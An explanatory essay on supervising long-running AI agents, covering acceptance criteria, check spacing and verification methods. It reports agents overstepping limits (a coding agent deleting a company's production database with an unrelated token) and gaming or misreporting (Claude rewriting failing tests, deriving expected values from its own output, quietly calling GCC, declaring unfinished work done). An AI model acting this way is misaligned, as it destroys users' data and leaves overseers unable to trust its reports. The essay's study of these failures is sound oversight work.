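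OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* similarly compares a weak goal with a stronger one. The weak goal is to implement the plan in a given file. The stronger goal is to port a software library (rewrite it in another programming language), keep it compatible with programs that already use it, and pass the library's original unit tests. Those tests existed before the agent started, so the agent couldn't have shaped them to suit its code.

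Supervisors can ask an agent to propose the conditions its work must meet. In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness in which one agent built an application and another evaluated it. Before each block of work, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the two agents revised this "sprint contract" until they agreed. One block, covering the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also graded each block on several measures, and a block failed if it scored below a fixed minimum on any of them. A human supervisor could read such a contract before the agent writes any code for that block. But missing criteria are harder to notice than wrong ones, so it helps if the supervisor writes down a few of their own first.

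The order of milestones also matters. Schwartz's worst error was in the formula that everything else depended on, and a wrong formula is easiest to correct before other work uses it. A supervisor can ask the agent which assumptions the later steps will use and make those the first deliverables, even if they look dull.

The plan should specify what happens when the agent can't meet a condition. *ExecPlans and PLANS.md* (Vaughan, 2026) gives four reasons to end a cycle of repairs: the checks pass, the agent has used up its attempts, the remaining errors have stopped changing, or the next decision needs human judgement. Only the first means the work is ready. Without the other three, an agent may go on for hours, or find a way to make the check pass without fixing the fault.

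### Work that splits and work that doesn't

Some projects divide into parts that succeed or fail separately. If the historian finds one badly transcribed page, the other 399 may still be fine. But in a Boltzmann solver, each stage uses the results of earlier ones. A small error in recombination changes when light could first travel freely, which changes how far the light smoothed out small ripples, and the error carries through to the final numbers.

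Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that started as the first kind of work and turned into the second. In early 2026 Carlini, also a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. No agent was in charge. Each picked the next obvious problem and claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version control system made the second choose another.

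This worked well while there were hundreds of independent tests to pass, because each agent could fix a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents got no further than one would have.

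Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, the agents could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow the search. Different agents could now fix different bugs. Their work still wasn't fully independent, because some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler.

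Mishra-Sharma used CLASS in a similar way. His single agent worked through the solver's stages in sequence and compared intermediate values with CLASS to find where the two programs began to differ. In both projects, a trusted version of the whole program made it possible to test one part at a time. A new calculation has no such version to compare against, so a supervisor has much less reason to accept a late stage that depends on earlier ones before someone has examined them.

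The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build Linux for three families of processor. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the programs the compiler produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic checks on every commit, but he couldn't fix everything. Carlini, who used to test companies' products for security holes, warns that people easily take passing tests to mean a project is finished, when that is rarely true.

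### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

In their published advice on long-running agents, both companies want the supervisor to define "done" in writing before the work starts. They differ more on what should be written down.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes two failures. Agents tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context halfway, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, agents starting a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare it finished. Anthropic therefore had a first agent expand the request into a feature list, and later agents work through it step by step. For a copy of the company's own chat website, the list had over 200 features, all initially marked as failing. One entry involves clicking the "New Chat" button and verifying that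 a new conversation appears in the sidebar, which someone who has never written a program can do.

The first agent wrote the list in JSON, a rigid data format, which makes tampering less likely but does not prevent it. Models were less likely to wrongly change or delete entries in JSON than in ordinary formatted text, according to ZenML's summary of Anthropic's work.

OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a guide for its Codex agent, emphasizes using commands to verify progress. It recommends one objective and one stopping condition, with checkpoints and a short progress log. It also advises supervisors to state what the agent must not change. If the agent's status reports become vague, it recommends tightening the goal and specifying the next checkpoint, the command that will verify it and what should make the agent pause.

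*The ExecPlan Pattern* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a more elaborate version with four files. The first holds the goals, limits and "done when" criteria, and stays fixed throughout the run. The second divides the work into milestones, each with acceptance criteria and a validation command. The third sets the working rules, including keeping changes small and always validating them. The fourth records decisions, known problems and current status. With this arrangement, Codex worked on a design application for about 25 hours and wrote roughly 30,000 lines of code.

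A planning template from one of OpenAI's code repositories, which Morph reproduces, also calls for the exact test commands and the expected output of each. A non-specialist can compare the expected output with the actual output without fully understanding either, though the comparison is less useful if the agent wrote both.

In its later harness with the sprint contracts, Anthropic had a planning agent describe the product and the overall technical design but leave out finer detail, because a mistake there would spread through everything built on it. After Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the run, but it kept the planner because the builder attempted too little without one. The company's view is that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. That makes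 sense for a developer who wants a better application, but a supervisor who can't judge the finished work still needs milestones, even with a more capable model, because they provide smaller things to accept or reject.

The evidence behind all this advice is thin. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for a game-making program to a single agent and to the full harness. The harness cost over 20 times as much, but its game worked, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. This was only one comparison, and the harness added a planner, contracts and an evaluator together, so we can't tell which of them helped. OpenAI's guide supports its advice with examples. It also tells users that they needn't monitor a goal because Codex will stop when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. But an agent's confidence can be premature. In Schwartz's project, Claude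 was confident that it had finished Stage 1 after completing 7 of the stage's 14 tasks.

### Limits on authority

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he wrote while still trying to repair the damage.

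The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, it found a login credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It needed an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete the production volume, which his customers were using.

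Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Railway eventually recovered all the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane, an experienced developer, had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. He concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Unlike a rule in a prompt, a token that can't delete volumes protects them even if the model fails to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Codex* also has limits of this kind, according to its documentation. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, separately from the rules on when the agent must ask for approval, and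 network access is off by default.

A narrower credential would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying customers could already limit a token to one project or one environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the job required. Either way, a supervisor can't infer what a key can do from why it was created. It helps to ask the provider how much damage an agent could do with a given key. Keys the task doesn't need shouldn't be on the machine where the agent works.

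PocketOS kept staging and production separate, but the same key gave access to both. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume also had the same name in each. Separate environments protect the live system only if the agent can't get from one to the other. In Carlini's compiler project, by contrast, agents could act without asking permission, but each ran in its own container, a sealed-off workspace, with no internet access. One agent accidentally shut down the loop that kept it running and lost only its own session.

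Finally, Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions by programs were immediate. The company knew about this difference. Another customer had lost a volume the same way on April 13, and an employee explained in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48 hours applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the delay to deletions by programs.

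Crane wanted providers to go further and require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. But a supervisor working outside their field may approve a dangerous command because they don't recognise it as dangerous. A delay doesn't require them to recognise the danger in advance. Where there is no delay, the supervisor can reserve whole categories of action for themselves, such as deleting, paying, publishing and sending. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pursuing a refund collects evidence and drafts replies, while the user keeps control of consent and anything irreversible.

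These limits don't make the agent's work more accurate. For example, an agent with no internet access and a read-only copy of the clinic's records can still incorrectly report a 90% recovery rate.

### Where constraints fail

A constraint offers little protection if the agent can rewrite it. Mishra-Sharma considers it crucial that Claude can edit CLAUDE.md as it works, so that the file collects lessons for later sessions. But the file also contains the supervisor's rules, and a supervisor who doesn't reread it may not notice if Claude changes one.

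*spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a second cosmology project, in which Claude wrote all of the code and more than 950 tests for a program that calculates small distortions in the background radiation's spectrum. This time physicists supervised the work, but they had no complete open-source program to compare Claude's with. Claude tended to change failing tests to fit the code, and it took some of the expected values from the program's own output. As a result, 375 tests passed while the program was underestimating one physical process by a factor of about 100 billion. The physicists discovered this only when they compared the output with published results.

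The progress file helps prevent repeated mistakes, but it also caused trouble. It grew to several hundred lines, and some early entries recorded tentative conclusions that later turned out to be wrong. An agent starting a new session cannot tell which entries those are, so it may rely on them.

A supervisor can partly address this problem by keeping the acceptance conditions and reference values where the agent can read but not change them. The version history also shows any edits to tests, and the supervisor can ask for an explanation of each one. Baker and colleagues now require everyone who contributes to their program to name an independent source for each expected value, such as a published result or a known formula. A non-specialist can enforce much of this rule, because seeing that an expected value came from the program under test doesn't require training in physics.

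Agents can also follow a rule in letter only. Claude could obey the instruction to run the tests before every commit even while those tests covered only one set of parameters. Carlini had asked for a compiler written from scratch with no dependencies, but one piece of code needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs compiled to over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The agents' compiler therefore calls GCC for that step. Carlini acknowledges that Claude "simply cheats here". A supervisor who only tested whether Linux started would have missed this.

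Even the PocketOS rules had such a gap. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", meaning commands to the version control system. Deleting a database volume is far more destructive, but it isn't a git command. The agent called the deletion a violation anyway, and Crane agreed. Written rules tend to cover the dangers their authors thought of, and someone new to a field will think of fewer.

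The completion loop has a similar weakness, because the agent trying to stop also writes "DONE". The loop gives the agent up to 20 chances to report that work remains, but it can't detect a false "DONE" unless it also runs a test that the agent doesn't control.

Failures are hardest to notice when an agent faithfully pursues the wrong target. If CLASS contains an error, a solver that matches it perfectly has the same error. Carlini says the program checking the agents' work must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. While working on spectroxide, Claude repeatedly drifted towards a simpler approximation when the physicists wanted the full calculation. Requiring a plan before each change let them redirect it early, but this worked because they knew the difference between the two methods.

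A supervisor outside the field may write the wrong target into the plan herself. If the clinic manager, trying to be precise, had asked for the recovery rate among patients with complete records, the agent could have followed every rule, passed every milestone and still reported 90%.

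## How often to stop the agent and check

Even with a sound plan, the supervisor has to decide how much the agent may do between checks. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole job, then the job succeeds with probability p^n. Schwartz's plan had 102 tasks. An agent that got each one right 99% of the time would get all of them right about 36% of the time. At 99.9% per task, that rises to about 90%.

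Errors compound this way only when later work depends on earlier work, as in a chain of mathematical reasoning but not in the historian's separate pages. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a batch of results from an internal model in October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

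### A half-life for agents

Most real jobs don't have a countable number of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) used time instead. He took METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and asked what would happen if an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a human would need. In survival analysis, this is a constant hazard rate. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with the length of the task, and METR's 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

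The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fit human testers less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

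In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate for agents too and accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while humans had a k of 0.37. METR fits a third curve, the log-logistic, whose formula METR (2026) set out in March. The choice of curve matters little near the 50% mark but a great deal at high reliability. Here is what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours.

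| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Log-logistic, with a slope of 1 | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Weibull, with k = 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 25 seconds |

We can't tell from the data which row is right, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". So a supervisor who needs near-certainty can't get it by keeping assignments shorter than a published horizon.

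*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling hazard in METR's curve can't show that an agent becomes more reliable during a run, because the average error rate can fall while the rate on each task stays the same. Suppose an agent makes an error about once an hour on hard tasks and once in a hundred hours on easy ones. After three hours it has failed on 95% of the hard tasks, so nearly all the surviving runs are on easy ones, and the average error rate has dropped steeply. METR's results suggest that tasks do differ in this way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. This gives supervisors a reason to make the first check early, since it may reveal that the agent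 can't do the task at all, in which case another attempt won't help.

Zhao also tested whether the length of a task itself causes errors. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed the next. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got all 24 right in only 573 of 800 runs. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Because the test used only simple arithmetic, the result may not hold for larger models or real work. If it does, giving the agent only the next part of the job would reduce its errors as well as limit the damage from each one.

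Data from real work also fit a simple half-life poorly. According to The Rundown AI's account of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%. Under a simple half-life, doubling the task length should square the success rate, which would give about 21% for the longer tasks in October. The actual 35% is higher, as a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce. This is only a rough test, because researchers choose what to delegate and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over those months.

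### The best spacing between checks

Computer scientists solved a similar problem for calculations that run for weeks on thousands of processors. A fault will probably occur before such a run ends, so the program saves its state at intervals and restarts from the last saved copy. In 1974 John Young worked out how often a program should save.

Let c be the time a check takes, r the rate at which errors arrive, and T the amount of work between checks. Checking adds c/T to each hour of work. A crash announces itself, on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work, and crashes therefore waste rT/2 per hour. Frequent checks raise the first cost and rare checks raise the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives Young's formula:

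T = √(2c/r)

Anne Benoit, Yves Robert and colleagues have extended this reasoning to silent errors, such as a memory fault that changes a number without stopping the program. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's spacing remains a good approximation even if the alarm comes late, because the delay adds the same loss to each error however often the program saves. The answer changes if there is no alarm and only the check reveals the error. Nobody then knows which part of the interval was sound, so all of it has to be redone, and each error costs T instead of T/2. Minimising c/T + rT gives a shorter spacing:

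T = √(c/r)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours makes about 0.087 errors per hour, assuming a constant hazard (r = ln 2 / 8). If each check takes 15 minutes, the best spacing between checks is about 2.4 hours when errors are obvious as soon as they occur, and about 1.7 hours when only a check reveals them. With checks 1.7 hours apart, roughly one interval in seven contains an error.

The exact spacing between checks isn't critical. By the same approximation, checking for silent errors every 1.7 hours adds about 29% to the cost of the work, and checking every 2.4 hours adds 31%. But checking every half hour adds 54%, nearly all of it from the supervisor's time.

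A realistic error rate matters more, and published horizons are a weak basis for estimating one. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its enlarged collection but had measured human times for only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Because the formula takes a square root, this would move the 1.7 hours only to between 1.1 and 2.6. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

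The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be much wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's trend to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. He estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. If each check takes 15 minutes, the 26.7-hour horizon implies checking every five and a half hours, and the 12-minute horizon implies checking at least every half hour. Naam is arguing against forecasts of rapid progress, and his comparison combines several estimates. But even if his ratio is ten times too high, a supervisor who relied on the benchmark would check far too rarely.

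The kind of task also matters. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that OpenAI's agents failed on 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which concern the software that runs a trained model. The best estimate of r is therefore probably the agent's record on similar jobs for the same supervisor. She will learn more from a dozen checked milestones, two of them bad, than from a general horizon.

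The 1.7 hours is how long the work would take a human. METR says agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the agent may need a check after 20 or 30 minutes. The formula also assumes that losing an hour of agent work matters as much as losing an hour of the supervisor's time. If it matters only a tenth as much, because she is busy with something else while the agent redoes the work and computing is cheap, the best interval between checks rises to more than four hours.

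The length of a check can depend on how much work there is to review, rather than being fixed at 15 minutes. If the supervisor has to read everything the agent wrote, twice as much work takes twice as long to read, so checking less often saves no reading time. The spacing of checks should depend only on the time each one takes regardless of the amount of work, such as the time she needs to find her place and remember what the agent was supposed to do. When that time is short, she can check often.

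Above all, the formula assumes that the check is reliable.

### What a weak check lets through

Suppose an agent delivers 100 pieces of work, of which 70 are good, and the supervisor accepts every good one. If her check has a miss rate of 50%, she also accepts 15 of the 30 bad ones, so about 18% of the 85 pieces she accepts are bad. With a miss rate of 10%, she accepts 3 bad pieces out of 73, or about 4%.

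With no check, 30% of the accepted work would be bad. The weak check helps, but nearly one in five accepted pieces is still wrong, and she can't tell which. A better agent would help as much as a better check. If 95 of the 100 pieces were good, even a check that missed half the bad ones would leave less than 3% of the accepted work bad.

These figures assume that she discards what she rejects. In practice she'll usually send it back, and a weak check then lets more bad work through. Suppose the 30 bad pieces come from tasks that the agent always gets wrong, like the third of tasks near GPT-5's horizon that it never completed. Half of them pass the first time. If each new attempt has the same 50% chance of passing, three quarters have passed by the second attempt and seven eighths by the third. She has then accepted about 26 bad pieces along with the 70 good ones, so 27% of the accepted work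 is bad, almost as much as the 30% with no check. After a second rejection, changing the task or asking someone else is better than requesting another attempt.

Weak checks also need to be closer together. If each check has a 50% chance of missing an error, the error lasts two intervals on average before it is caught, which doubles the lost work and shortens the best spacing from 1.7 hours to 1.2. But this holds only if each check has a fresh chance of finding the error. If a check can't detect a certain kind of error, repeating it takes time without catching any more of them. For example, looking at Schwartz's plot again would not have revealed that Claude had tuned the curves to match.

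The supervisor should also keep earlier accepted versions, because an error that went unnoticed in two checks is also in the latest one. A commit history like Mishra-Sharma's keeps every version.

### When delegation pays

Checking takes time that the supervisor could have spent on the work. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about working with AI, compares three quantities: how long the task would take a person, how likely the agent is to succeed, and how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its result. If the agent fails, the person still has to do the task. Delegation therefore saves time when instructing and checking take less time than the person would need for the task multiplied by the agent's chance of success.

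OpenAI reported a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. At that rate, delegating saves time only if instructing and checking take less than 46% of the time the person would need to do the task alone. If they take an hour, a four-hour task takes 3.2 hours on average, including the times when the agent fails and the person has to do it themselves. A two-hour task takes slightly more than two hours, so delegating it saves no time.

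"Human time" has no obvious meaning for a supervisor who can't do the task at any speed. She can't substitute the hours a specialist would need, because those hours aren't hers to spend. Instead, she has to weigh the agent against her best alternative, which may be hiring the specialist, waiting until one is free, or going without the result. She must also count the damage from bad work she accepts, which Mollick's comparison can leave out only if the person notices when the agent has failed.

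Suppose a lawyer charges the owner with the foreign supply contract $3,000 for a full review or $800 to check the agent's. The agent's review is good 70% of the time, and a missed clause costs $30,000. If the owner relies on her own reading and catches half of the bad reviews, she has a 15% chance of accepting a bad one, which is an expected loss of $4,500. Another 15% of the time she rejects the review and pays the lawyer $3,000, which adds $450. Her average cost is $4,950, far more than the $3,000 she would pay by going straight to the lawyer.

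If instead she pays the lawyer to check the agent's review, and he catches 90% of the bad ones, the remaining risk costs her $900 on average, and full reviews to replace the rejected ones cost $810. Including his checking fee, she pays about $2,500, which is less than a full review costs. These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the lawyer's own full review is perfect. Still, the agent's success rate is the same in both cases, so whether using the agent saves her money depends on who checks its work. If a missed clause cost only $3,000, relying on her own reading would be cheapest.

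Christian Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. In their model, the cost of having machines carry out work falls rapidly, while the cost of verifying it falls much more slowly because verification depends on human time and experience. This widens the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. They also argue that a firm can rationally deploy unverified work when others bear part of the damage. The owner, who pays for any missed clause herself, has more reason to hire the lawyer than a consultant who passes the same four pages on to a client. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that supervisors may skip checks even when they understand the arithmetic.

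### Fixed intervals and triggered checks

The spacing formulas assume that an error can ruin only the work done since the last check. Cursor deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so no practical interval between checks would have been short enough to prevent it. The supervisor has to check such actions before the agent takes them, however recent the last check was.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose checks before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, at points of high uncertainty, and wherever an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. A confirmation that appears after a payment or a sent message comes too late. They examined 63 public papers, product documents and governance texts about agents. Tool use was clearly visible in 40 of them, but only 6 made clear where the checkpoints were, and only 2 explained how to recover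 from a wrong action. Developers may have controls they don't describe in public, but a supervisor choosing a product can't count on its documentation to show when the agent will stop and ask.

*Position* (Mo, 2026), a paper on agents in science, suggests requiring human review after a set number of experiments or hours of computing, and whenever the work enters a new stage, the agent's confidence falls below a set level, or the output departs from the expected pattern. The paper also proposes varying the depth of review, with automated checks on everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and a full review of high-stakes claims.

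Triggers based on stages or spending are easy for a non-specialist to use because a program can count both. Triggers based on confidence or anomalies are less dependable. An agent that mistakes unfinished work for finished work reports no drop in confidence, and few automatic alarms would have flagged Schwartz's uncertainty band for looking too smooth. Checks at fixed or random times are still needed to catch silent failures because they happen whether or not anything looks wrong.

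Requiring approval for every action puts a check before each dangerous step, but for each one there are hundreds of requests to approve harmless steps, and people soon approve out of habit. Dangerous steps may be rare enough to single out. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, just 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public API appeared irreversible, so a supervisor who reviewed only those would get about one request per 125 actions. However, Claude classified the actions from limited context, and an action can look reversible when it isn't, as with a deletion that also removes the backups.

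In the same study, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something needs correcting.

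This looks like a sensible move from checking constantly to checking when something prompts it, but other explanations also fit the figures. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, without interrupting it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the outset, or may have taken on harder work. An interruption shows that the user wanted to change something, not necessarily that they caught an error.

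Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These pauses help a supervisor outside the field because she doesn't have to spot the problem first, but they cover only the doubts the agent raises. For any other problem, she has to interrupt at the right moment. Experienced developers can do that because they recognise mistakes in code, but the clinic manager, watching her agent drop 200 incomplete records, would see no reason to stop it.

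## Checks that take less skill than the work

The clinic manager can find the fault in her agent's script without knowing statistics. She can copy the records, add 1,000 invented patients with blank follow-up entries and run the script again. It will still report a 90% recovery rate, even though the records now include outcomes for only 800 of 2,000 patients. The unchanged rate shows that the script ignores missing outcomes.

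She can do this in a few minutes without any idea of the true rate. Other checks need more knowledge or preparation, and they differ widely in how many wrong results get past them.

### Known answers, limiting cases and totals

The weakest useful check is to run the agent's work on a problem whose answer the supervisor already knows. Before relying on a new payroll program, she can run last month's payroll, which an accountant has approved, and compare the totals. This will expose gross errors such as a wrong tax table, but it covers only the cases she tries. Mishra-Sharma's solver, for example, could pass its tests because they all used the same set of parameters. Famous textbook problems are a poor choice because the agent may already know the answer and fit the code to it.

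Limiting cases are extremes where the answer is obvious. A loan at zero interest costs nothing to borrow, and an empty bridge doesn't bend under traffic. Physicists use such checks constantly, and Schwartz asked for one when he told Claude to confirm that its formulas reduced to simpler ones. A supervisor only has to think of an extreme case and know what should happen in it. But the check misses many errors because they have no effect at the extreme, as when a loan program that calculates interest incorrectly still gives the right balance at a zero rate.

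A supervisor can check totals that must stay the same however complicated the work in between. Money that leaves one account has to arrive in another, and a simulation of planets orbiting a star shouldn't gain or lose energy. Such a check covers a whole run rather than one case, and it is good at finding lost or duplicated records. It can't detect an error that preserves the total, such as crediting Mr Lee's payment to Ms Lau.

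### Relations between answers

Supervisors often know how two answers should be related even when they don't know either answer. They can run a program twice, changing the input in a known way, and check whether the results are related as expected. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998, and it is especially useful for programs that have no test oracle, meaning no practical way to tell whether an output is correct.

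Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks an agent for a program that shows how savings grow at 5% a year, compounded annually. She knows that $1,000 should become $1,050 after one year, and the program gives that result. But the agent has used simple interest, which pays 5% of the original deposit every year. Her test doesn't reveal the error because both methods give the same balance after one year.

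She then tests a relation that should hold between the program's answers. If she withdraws the money after two years and immediately deposits it for three more at the same rate, she should end up with as much as if she had left it alone for five. The program gives $1,250 for five years. For two years it gives $1,100, and when she enters $1,100 for three years, it gives $1,265. The $1,250 and $1,265 should be equal, so the program is wrong, and she knows this without calculating the correct figure of $1,276.28.

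The formulas show why. Under compound interest, a deposit grows by a factor of 1.05^t in t years, and 1.05² × 1.05³ = 1.05⁵. Under simple interest, the factor is 1 + 0.05t, and (1 + 0.05 × 2) × (1 + 0.05 × 3) = 1.265, whereas 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25.

Relations can also miss errors. Here is how her checks would do on that program and on another that compounds correctly but uses the wrong rate.

| Check | Simple interest at 5% | Compound interest at 4% |
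|---|---|---|
| $1,000 becomes $1,050 after one year | Passes | Fails with $1,040 |
| Doubling the deposit doubles the balance after five years | Passes | Passes |
| Two years and then three more give the same balance as five | Fails with $1,265 and $1,250 | Passes |

The wrong rate affects both sides of each relation equally, so only the known answer reveals it. Work with errors is much harder to get past both checks than past either one alone.

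People often know how a change to a program's input should affect its output, even if they don't know the field. Sorting the rows of a spreadsheet shouldn't change an average, and entering all the prices in cents instead of dollars should make the total 100 times larger. An agent can suggest other relations like these, but the supervisor should be able to see why each one must hold. An agent that wrongly assumes savings earn simple interest might suggest checking that the interest is the same every year, and its incorrect program would pass.

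### Starting again from the raw data

A supervisor can also delete everything the agent produced except its scripts and report, run the scripts on the original data and compare the results with the report. She needs a copy of the data that the agent couldn't change, and instructions simple enough for her to follow. The comparison catches invented numbers, results edited by hand and results from an outdated file. If the scripts also produce the report's tables, there are fewer ways for a number from the wrong experiment to get into them.

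But a script repeats its own mistakes, so rerunning the clinic's script will give 90% every time. The manager learns more by giving someone else the raw data and the question without the script, so that they have to make the choices again. If they get 80%, she learns that the answer depends on a choice nobody had told her about, even if she can't say who chose better. If they also get 90%, the answer could still be wrong, because both analyses may have left out the incomplete records. This is a particular risk when AI models did both.

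### A trusted reference and tests the agent hasn't seen

A supervisor can check a wide range of cases by comparing the agent's program with a trusted reference, such as CLASS for the cosmology solver or GCC for the compiler. She has to know that specialists trust the reference, that both programs received the same input, and how closely the results should agree. She doesn't need to guess in advance what might go wrong, because any error that changes a result in the cases she compares will show up as a difference, unless the reference shares the error. This check often can't be used on original work, because no reference exists.

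All these checks become weaker if the agent can see them in advance. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. The figure will be lower in ordinary work because those tasks had no honest solution, but the supervisor of a hard task may not know whether it is possible.

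A supervisor can keep some test cases hidden from the agent, or choose cases at random after it has finished. For instance, a historian could check 30 random pages of her agent's transcription. If a tenth of the pages were bad, the chance that all 30 would be good is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If she finds no bad pages, she can be fairly confident that fewer than one page in ten is bad, but she can't conclude that every page is good. When every case in a random sample from a large batch is good, the upper limit on the batch's error rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of cases checked, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 cases.

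A hidden case also stops being a reliable check once the supervisor tells the agent that the case failed and why. The agent can then fix only that case, so the supervisor needs a new one.

### How a small program checked 17 million lines

A mathematical proof covers every case, so it removes the need for sampling, but somebody has to check the proof. If the proof is formal, the checking is mechanical. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

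On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since his student days, but he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end, so he was supervising work beyond his own.

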